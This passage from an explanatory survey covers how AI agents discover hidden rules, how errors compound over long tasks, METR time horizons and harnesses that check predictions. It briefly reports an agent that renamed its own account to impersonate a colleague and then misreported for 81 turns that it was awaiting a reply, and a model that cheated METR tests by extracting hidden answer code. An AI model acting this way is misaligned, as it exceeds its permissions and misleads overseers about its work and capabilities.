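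Models that won their games corrected 451 of 593 mistaken beliefs about mechanisms (76%), about the same rate as people who won (11 of 15, or 73%). The count of mistaken beliefs may be much higher for models partly because they write down what they believe so explicitly. These figures don't show how often models in general revise false beliefs, because players who never corrected a serious mistake would seldom have won. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned many of the labels, and the researchers checked samples of them by hand.

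### Hidden rules in plain text

ARC-AGI-3 tests both learning rules and seeing shapes on a grid. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the visual part. It contains 70 games in which the player sees only a short string of characters and each action is a single character. The rules and winning conditions are hidden. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player's bridge is too short to cross a three-character barrier, and the player must discover that standing on a particular symbol makes the bridge three times as long. Many games include a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up the level's limited steps.

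The researchers ran the models between May and August 2026. The strongest, Claude Opus 5, beat 50 games, and the weakest, a small open model called Qwen 3.6 27B, beat one. Together, the models in the basic harness beat 57. They beat 9 of the 20 games in the two hardest of seven tiers, but the researchers had sorted the games into tiers by how hard machines found them, so a low score there is partly a result of the sorting.

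In the most informative test, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no advice on strategy. It beat 69 of the 70 games with this description, up from 18 without it. This test separates applying rules from discovering them more clearly than the renamed planning problems could. Gemini 3.1 Pro could plan well enough to win almost every game once it knew the rules, so its main difficulty was discovering them.

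The researchers also rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level in about as many steps as people took. A few months earlier, it had scored 0.4% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games. Five public games are a small and relatively easy sample, and the DiG-bench harness also kept the model's reasoning between moves. Even so, the result suggests that the very low scores of March 2026 were largely due to the visual format and the harness used then, and understated how well models could discover simple rules.

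More elaborate harnesses didn't help with the DiG-bench games. Prime Agent, a harness running Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on DiG-bench's two hardest tiers it did no better than Opus 5 in the basic harness.

At least one person beat each game on the first attempt. This shows that the games are fair, but not that most people could win them, because many of these players enjoyed puzzles and some played for more than an hour. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, guessed that models would match humans on DiG-bench by mid-2027. The published runs predate GPT-6 Astra and the November models, which may already have narrowed the gap.

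### Carrying a rule into the next attempt

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a later test that includes models from September, uses 20 text games with hidden rules that are either new or contrary to common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same.

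The best human players reached an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Their lead over Opus 5.5 depends on choosing the best players after seeing the scores, since the top three people averaged 79.1. Opus 5.5 also averaged higher than the best human players across all attempts, 61.0 to 53.5. Agents often stopped exploring once they found a strategy that partly worked, while people tried more varied actions.

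How an agent stores its experience also affects what it learns. Some methods turn each attempt into a short list of lessons. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one such method wrote a rule after a combination failed, and the rule also excluded many others, including one that would have succeeded. Because the agent then avoided those combinations, it never saw the evidence that would have corrected the rule. The best way to store experience also depends on the model. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record of past attempts worked better than any of the methods that summarised them, but with Claude Opus 5, two of the summarising methods reached higher peak scores than the full record.

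An agent could also learn a rule and still use it badly. In a game about running a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but filled the rooms in an order that left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize states that its games have deterministic rules, closed-ended goals and a narrow format, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Deterministic rules make learning much faster, because one trial shows what an action does in a given state. If an action causes harm one time in ten, an agent needs 22 trials for a 90% chance of seeing the harm at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). AutumnBench includes randomness in 17 of its 43 worlds, but its published results cover only models from 2025.

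A player with a closed-ended goal can tell when it has succeeded, but an agent asked to tidy a disk gets no such signal. It may believe it has finished when it has broken something that nobody will use until next month. Liu and colleagues note that many mechanisms in ARC-AGI-3 have immediate, visible effects, and they recommend that future tests include delayed effects and hidden states.

Mistakes in the games also do little lasting harm. A player can reset the level, undo a move in some games, or experiment in a sandbox, but an agent can't learn about irreversible actions that way.

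## How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent that has worked out the rules of its environment still has to apply them repeatedly. Freeing disk space safely might take fifty commands, each depending on what the earlier ones did. Accuracy that looks excellent for single predictions may be too low for the whole job.

### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and any single error ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting pᵗ equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon at that success rate:

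H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table gives the approximate number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to each level.

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Going from 99% to 99.5% raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138, although the score on a single-step benchmark would rise by only half a percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that slowing progress on short tasks can hide exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate but drew the opposite conclusion, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

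The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. In practice, one error can make the next more likely, which shortens the horizon, and an agent can sometimes repair an error, which lengthens it.

### How an error leads to unfamiliar states

One reason errors lead to more errors is that they put an agent in states its training didn't cover. Suppose an agent trained to copy an expert picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the demonstrations contain few examples of what to do after one. In the worst case, the agent gets every step after its first mistake wrong.

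Over a task of T steps, the chance that the first error falls on any particular step is at most ε. An error on the first step can spoil all T steps, an error on the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most:

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1) / 2

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the standard bound, T²ε, for tasks in which the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Making a task ten times as long multiplies this bound by a hundred. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, the sum above gives about 5 spoiled steps, compared with 0.1 for an agent that returns to the expert's path immediately after each error.

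Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), resembles the correction that Ortega and colleagues proposed: the agent acts, and the expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches. The agent then trains again on the original demonstrations and the new data together. After several rounds, the training data cover the states that the agent's own mistakes lead to. The bound on the extra cost becomes roughly

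u · T · ε

where ε is now the error rate in those states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If mistakes are cheap to repair, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic bound returns. DAgger can teach an agent what to do after a wrong turn, but it can't make the deletion of an only copy cheap.

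The Manhattan taxi models are consistent with this account. The model trained on random walks, which include many bad moves, handled detours far better than the model trained on shortest paths.

A rollout is more fragile than a series of real actions because no observation arrives to correct it. Suppose an agent is predicting the pressure in a pump. Each prediction adds a new error of up to δ, and the pump's dynamics multiply any existing error by L. After n steps, the total error can reach:

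δ · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

After 50 steps, this comes to about 10δ if L is 0.9, 50δ if L is 1, and 1,164δ if L is 1.1. The same model can therefore support long rollouts in an environment that dampens errors but only short ones in an environment that amplifies them. Predictions about files tend to be either entirely right or entirely wrong. An agent that wrongly predicts that a folder is empty will also be wrong in every later prediction that depends on that one, which is one way the consistency ratio can fall below 1. An agent that observes the result of each action can notice the failed prediction and stop.

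### When a model reads its own mistakes

Errors can also affect a language model through its context. Sinha and colleagues built a task that tests execution almost on its own. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter English words. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt contains all the knowledge the model needs, and the model doesn't have to plan because the words it receives determine each step.

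The researchers tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered directly without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Larger models went more turns without an error, even when they were no more accurate on the first turn.

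Errors accumulated partly because accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline came from new errors rather than old ones carried forward.

Accuracy might have fallen because the context grew longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes affected its later answers. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the past answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the longer context did have an effect. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But accuracy fell as the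 share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models.

Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a model trained to produce a likely continuation will continue a record full of errors with more errors. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples.

Unlike ordinary models, Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps didn't protect them from earlier errors in the same way, and asking them to check their answers solved only part of the problem. Removing earlier turns from the context did help.

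A model can ignore its earlier answers in this task and recompute the total, because the list of words is still in the conversation. An agent that has deleted the wrong file can't ignore its mistake, because it has changed the computer as well as the text. Even if reasoning removes self-conditioning, the agent may still be in an unfamiliar state.

A separate test in 2025 gave models many words at once and measured the longest list whose values they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, couldn't get past six. GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step, but a model can add numbers in any order, so this was not a chain of 2,176 dependent steps.

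### What recovery does to the formula

The claim that long tasks must fail depends on the assumption that agents never recover. Suppose an agent that is on track makes an error with probability e at each step, and an agent that is off track gets back with probability r. In the long run, it must leave the track as often as it returns. If q is the share of steps on which it is on track, then:

q · e = (1 − q) · r, so q = r / (e + r)

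If an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and a 20% chance of recovering at each step after that, it will be on track about 95% of the time, however long the task. Without recovery, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps. With only a 1% chance of recovering at each step, it would be on track about 50% of the time over a long task.

The compounding formula applies again when errors are irreversible. If one error in twenty can't be undone and the other rates stay the same, half of all runs will contain an irreversible error within about 1,450 steps. Over long tasks, the rate of irreversible errors matters more than the total error rate, and a benchmark that counts all errors alike doesn't measure that rate.

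An agent has to notice an error before it can recover from it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate each complete record. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

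In one run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It opened the administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It never rechecked, although it had evidence that its message had gone to the wrong person.

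Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its outside effects, such as a renamed account. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that a restored agent may repeat an action it has already completed, such as a payment.

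These findings show how recovery fails but not how often it succeeds, because the study excluded runs in which an agent made an error, repaired it and finished the task. Some of the failures had little to do with prediction. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the source data, a provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

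### A million steps without an error

A harness can also catch errors before they take effect. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Under the compounding formula, an agent that makes one error in a thousand steps has practically no chance of completing it.

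MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and made a new call for each move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which were passed to the next call. The whole solution was therefore a chain of more than a million next-state predictions.

For each move, the harness collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If the correct answer has probability p and a single wrong answer takes the rest, the vote picks the correct one with probability:

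1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and a required lead k of 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of completing the puzzle is 34%. With k at 4, the chance is 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for a lead of 3, and the system finished the puzzle without an error.

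This refutes the claim that a language model's errors must eventually make any long task fail. But the method works only if someone divides the task into small steps in advance and supplies the strategy. A short description also has to contain everything that matters about the current state. On every step, the model has to be more likely to give the correct answer than any single wrong one, and the harness has to detect when two answers are the same.

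The errors must also be largely independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never failed on the same move. Even so, one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds to settle. Meyerson and colleagues found that repeated errors tended to occur with very long or badly formatted answers, so the harness discarded such answers.

These conditions would be hard for an agent to meet in an unfamiliar environment. If it has misunderstood what a command does, it may make the same wrong prediction in every sample, and voting will then select it.

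*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can attend to at once. MAKER handled a million steps by giving the model a short description of the task's current state in each call, which limited its exposure to its own earlier output. The current state of most work can't be described so briefly.

### How METR measures the length of a task

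Counting steps is a poor way to compare ordinary tasks, since one step might list files and another might redesign a program. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses the time a human expert needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR estimates this horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success on software tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

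The horizon rose quickly during 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports estimates of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite contained few tasks long enough to test the model properly. After a January expansion, the suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person 8 hours or more (METR, 2026). METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

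*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's first study, in 2025, found a doubling time of seven months.

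Progress was weaker where success was harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its horizon also depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. In one case, the model extracted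 hidden code that contained the expected answer.

Everyday work may also be harder than the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' scores on a general capability index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates are extrapolations, not METR measurements, so they may account for part of the gap.

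### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

METR's data can also be used to test the compounding formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This is pᵗ with human minutes as the steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a horizon of 10 hours would complete a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks.

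In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this view. The evidence was a new analysis using the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter k for how the failure rate changes. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

0.5^((t/H)ᵏ)

A k of 1 gives the constant rate, and a lower k means the rate falls as the task goes on. For every model, k was significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. The table shows what these values would mean for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

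| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents thus do better on very long tasks than they would at a constant failure rate, and worse on short ones. METR measured success on separate tasks of different lengths, not when runs failed, so this pattern doesn't establish that agents become more reliable as they work. It could also arise because some tasks suit an agent and others don't. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that would take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. For those two-thirds, the outcome depended on the task rather than on random errors. If each task had its own constant failure rate, the combined results would still appear to show a falling rate.

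The minutes a person needs for a task aren't equal steps for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 systems and found that tasks were about equally hard for them whether a person needed 2 minutes or 30. If the risk of failure per human minute were constant, the 30-minute tasks would carry fifteen times the risk. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a different reading that fits the data about as well, in which a task's duration works like an opponent's rating in chess. On that reading, longer tasks are simply harder, and the failures can be explained without a chain of steps.

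Studies that lengthen the same task in a controlled way come closer to isolating the effect of task length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) defined a task's horizon as the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't count toward its length. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks, and collected over 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models across websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory lapses, such as forgetting an earlier constraint, accounted for a larger share of failures. In one database migration, for example, an agent deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data.

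Agents broke down at very different points. Some robot agents reliably moved a single block but failed completely when a task needed three moves in a row. Even 80% accuracy per move would have given them a 51% chance of completing all three, so the longer task must have introduced new difficulties. A language model labeled the causes of failure, and the researchers checked its labels against experts' labels on 40 runs.

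A longer history can also make the same task harder. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a 2025 study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the task was part of a longer interaction. The agents still had the information they needed in context, but they lost track of the goal or repeated themselves. A constant failure rate is therefore a useful first estimate but a poor description of how agents fail, because the rate depends on the task, the history and the chance to recover.

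The choice of curve matters most at high reliability, where there are few data. The Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the results about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A developer who wants an agent to delete files unattended can't safely infer the agent's 99% horizon from its 50% horizon.

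## Testing predictions against what happens

An agent is more likely to notice and recover from an error if it states exactly what it expects before it acts. Suppose it predicts that deleting a folder will free 40 gigabytes, but the free space doesn't change. It was wrong about the folder, the command or the disk, and it should find out which before it deletes anything else. It could have missed the error if it had predicted only that the clean-up would go well, because almost any result fits that prediction.

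### Rules written as a program

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from September 2026 that makes comparing predictions with outcomes part of an agent's work. The agent enters an environment whose rules it doesn't know, and the harness gives it tools for four operations.

The agent first writes the rules it has guessed as a program, P. The program takes the current observation o, an action a and a record z of relevant facts that the screen may not show, such as how many moves are left. It returns a predicted observation and an updated record:

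(ô', z') = P(z, o, a)

Next, the harness runs the program on every action taken so far and lists each result the program gets wrong. In one game, a program reproduced 138 of 139 recorded steps but failed to predict that a key would change colour. The agent added a rule for the colour change, and the program then reproduced all 139. Checking every action again matters because a repair can break rules that used to work. In another game, an agent without this tool changed its program to fix a problem on the third level. The new version got only 1 of 16 steps right on the first level, where the old one had got all 16.

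The agent then searches for a plan inside the program, without using any real actions. For the level with the colour-changing key, the search considered 795 distinct states and found a 15-move solution. The agent can also search for a route to a situation that would test an uncertain rule.

Finally, the harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the program's prediction. As long as they agree, it continues without calling the model. At the first mismatch, it discards the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected result to the model.

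Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that failed without this last check. In one game, the player has limited energy and can refuel at stations that work only once. The agent assumed that the stations were reusable and committed to a 43-action plan that involved returning to a station it had already used. The mistake was visible after the first action. The program had predicted that the station would still be there after the player left it, but the screen showed bare floor. The agent carried out the other 42 actions anyway, went back to the spent station and ran out of energy.

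### How much the checks help

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, which score a player on levels finished and actions used. They compared it with each model's usual coding harness, Claude Code or Codex, in which the model could already keep notes and run programs.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
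| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

With Schema, Fable 5 finished every game and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The training data of all three models ended before the games came out in March 2026, so the models are unlikely to have memorised solutions. But anyone designing a harness can study the public games, which are also easier than the private ones.

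To find out which parts of Schema mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Full | 72.9% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No history checks | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| No step-by-step checks | 52.4% |

Removing the step-by-step checks did the most harm. In that version, 58% of all actions came after a mismatch that should have stopped the plan. The agent without planning tools again showed that predicting and planning are separate abilities. In one level, its program passed all 252 history checks, but the agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full version.

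The size of each effect is uncertain. In the main evaluation, Opus 4.8 with the full version averaged 84.8% on these ten games, 12 points more than the same setup scored in the ablation. The ablation's limit of 2,000 actions per game can't explain the gap, because in the main evaluation the model cleared its last level in each game within 1,000 actions. The gap is larger than the 10.6 points lost by removing the history checks, so the parts could easily rank differently in another run.

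Schema also helped on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, the text games with hidden rules. GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won an average of 19.3 games with Schema and 8.7 with the basic harness. At maximum effort the averages were 20.3 and 18.0, so longer reasoning closed much of the gap between the two harnesses.

Work on other harnesses suggests that replay checks alone add less than Schema's totals imply. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of one coding agent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. One kept its rules as text, two also kept them as a program, and the fourth also had to replay its history. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two effort levels, the version with replay always scored highest, but its lead over the next best ranged from 0.6 to 6.8 points. It used about two to three times as much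 computation as the text version, and it came with ready-made templates that may explain part of its lead. Requiring a program without replay lowered GPT-5.5's score at both effort levels. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort finished every level with rules kept only as text, although it could still write short programs.

Keeping a complete record may account for much of Schema's advantage over Claude Code. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a simpler harness that logs every observation and action and lets the model search the log with code. With Fable 5, it scored 94.6% in a first pass, as Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati report in *Tycho* (2026), and 97.4% after some games were rerun and the better result counted.

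### Agents with a perfect simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) reached a much less encouraging result in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They gave nine models, including GPT-5, the newest, a simulator that let them try an action before taking it. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in Sokoban. The table gives averages over the four tasks for five of the models.

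| Model | Attempts in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average when they had the simulator, two did slightly better, and one did the same. When the models had to simulate before acting, average success fell further on every task. The clearest benefit was on the frozen lake, where one wrong step can end the attempt. GPT-5's success there rose from 77% to 89%.

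Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help label the reasons. Some agents simulated repeatedly without making progress, and others misread the results or lost track of the goal. Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured, so a plausible-looking simulation could make them more confident in a wrong guess. The researchers recommend simulating and comparing several actions. They also found that agents failed more often when they called the simulator more, though hard tasks could cause both.

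After fine-tuning on 531 successful examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the simulator more, but its success on the frozen lake rose only from 45% to 48%. The gains didn't carry over to a type of task that wasn't in the training examples.

### Why the results differ

Schema used newer models, all released between May and September 2026, which may be better at acting on a simulated result. In Tycho, a similar harness, an agent can ask an assistant to write a program that simulates the game and to recommend actions. Lehmann and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 took exactly the recommended action 35 times out of 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 634 times out of 644.

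The harnesses also left different work to the model. Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide which actions to simulate, interpret each result and remember it. Schema's search tool tries thousands of possibilities by itself, and its harness automatically compares predictions with results and stops the plan. A Schema agent also learns the rules by writing and correcting the program, whereas an agent with a ready-made simulator may never work them out. Neither study tested the other's models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the harness.

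Even the 2026 models could spend too much effort on prediction. Lehmann and colleagues compared several ways of using a program to predict the screens in the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with Opus 4.8 as the agent. Without a program, the agent scored 79.1%. When the harness required a repair after every failed check, the program's predictions matched 88.1% of the screens that followed, and the agent scored 83.1%. When the agent decided when to ask for a program, it scored 88.5%, although only 16.2% of the predictions matched.

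The match rate is a strict measure, since one wrong cell in a grid of 4,096 could make a prediction fail. The difference between the last two scores could also depend on which games were in the set. The automatic repairs took 1,192 calls to the assistant, compared with 147 when the agent chose, and five games ended because the agent had reached its limit on model calls. The extra calls are worthwhile only if the more accurate program leads to better actions.

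### Training on prediction errors

A harness leaves the model itself unchanged. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, instead trained a model on its own prediction errors. Their main task was designing molecules with five desired properties. Before a scoring program evaluated each molecule, the model, Qwen3-8B, had to predict the properties. The reward for each step was:

reward = (1 − α) · score + α · (1 − D)

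Here D measures how far the prediction was from the result, and α sets how much accuracy counts. A reward for accuracy alone would encourage the model to propose molecules whose properties are easy to predict, so the reward must also count the molecule's own score. The reward for a whole attempt was the reward for its best step, so wrong predictions at other steps did not lower it.

With 3,000 evaluations, the trained model's best molecules scored 4.385 on average, compared with 4.071 for an agent that had the same tools but made no predictions. An untrained agent that had to predict before acting scored 4.329, so most of the gain came from making predictions rather than from training on the errors. The 0.056 difference between the trained and untrained agents that made predictions is smaller than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues also ran what they call a preliminary test on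 ALFWorld, the household tasks used earlier to test next-state prediction. The score rose from 30.0 without prediction to 43.6 with the full method.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) proposes first rewarding the model only for predicting the next state, and then training it to complete tasks. The method needs no expert demonstrations, because each action produces the actual next state, which can be checked against the prediction.

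### What checking needs

An agent can check its predictions only against results it can see. Schema compares observations, so an effect that doesn't appear on the screen causes no mismatch. An agent can sometimes make a delayed effect visible sooner. For instance, after moving a folder, it can run the programs that might need it.

The rules must also be repeatable. ARC-AGI-3's rules are deterministic, so a single mismatch proves that something in the program is wrong. When outcomes are partly random, even a good program will sometimes mispredict, and many checks can fail to expose a bad one. If a command fails 1% of the time, a program that predicts it will never fail has a 61% chance of passing 50 checks (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), whose harness also replays its history, says that random or continuous environments would require significant extensions.

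The agent learns the rules from trials, so it needs to be able to experiment freely. In MazeBench, a large puzzle world, Schema took 2,638 actions to work out and test a rule for sliding on ice. Almost 25,000 actions later, it used the rule to plan a 38-step route through a new room, and every prediction was correct. Few real systems would allow that much experimenting.

Mistakes must also be reversible, because the harness can compare a prediction with the result only after the action. In the refuelling game, checking after each step would have prevented all but the first of the 43 actions. In other settings, that first action could do lasting damage.

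Even when all these conditions hold, a program that fits every past observation can be wrong about an action the agent hasn't tried. Lehmann and colleagues give an example from a game with a hidden limit on moves. A bar of 64 lit cells shrinks as the player moves, and after one move it shows 63. Because the display rounds to whole cells, any limit from 43 to 127 moves fits this observation. A program that sets the limit at 127 would pass every check and allow a 100-move route, although the player might run out of moves after 43.

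The agent can reduce this uncertainty by choosing actions for which the remaining explanations predict different results. In the same game, if a second move leaves 61 cells lit, the limit must be between 43 and 51. That test is safe, but the only way to find out whether some other actions are fatal may be to try them. Across three ways of using programs in Tycho with Opus 4.8, working programs made predictions before 22 game-ending failures and predicted none of the failures. Until an agent has lost once, its history contains no losses, so replaying that history can't reveal that the program lacks a rule for losing.

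## Whether models can predict their own success

When an agent can't safely test an action, it has to decide whether to try it, ask a person or stop. The right choice depends on how likely the agent is to succeed, and predicting that is separate from predicting what the action will do.

Suppose an agent has probability p of success, and that success gains 1 and failure loses 1. Going ahead alone is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Suppose also that a person can review the work, which subtracts 0.3 from the value of the outcome but catches every failure before it does harm. Asking for a review is then worth p − 0.3 on average, and stopping is worth 0. The agent should go ahead alone if p is above 70%, ask if p is between 30% and 70%, and stop if p is below 30%. An agent that overestimates p will go ahead when it should ask, and ask when it should stop.

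### Three experiments from 2025

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models' estimates of their own success. In the first, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately attempted the tasks. The researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved a task before giving its estimate.

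Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could still tell, to some extent, which tasks they would solve. The researchers measured this ability by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimated chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling successes from failures, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

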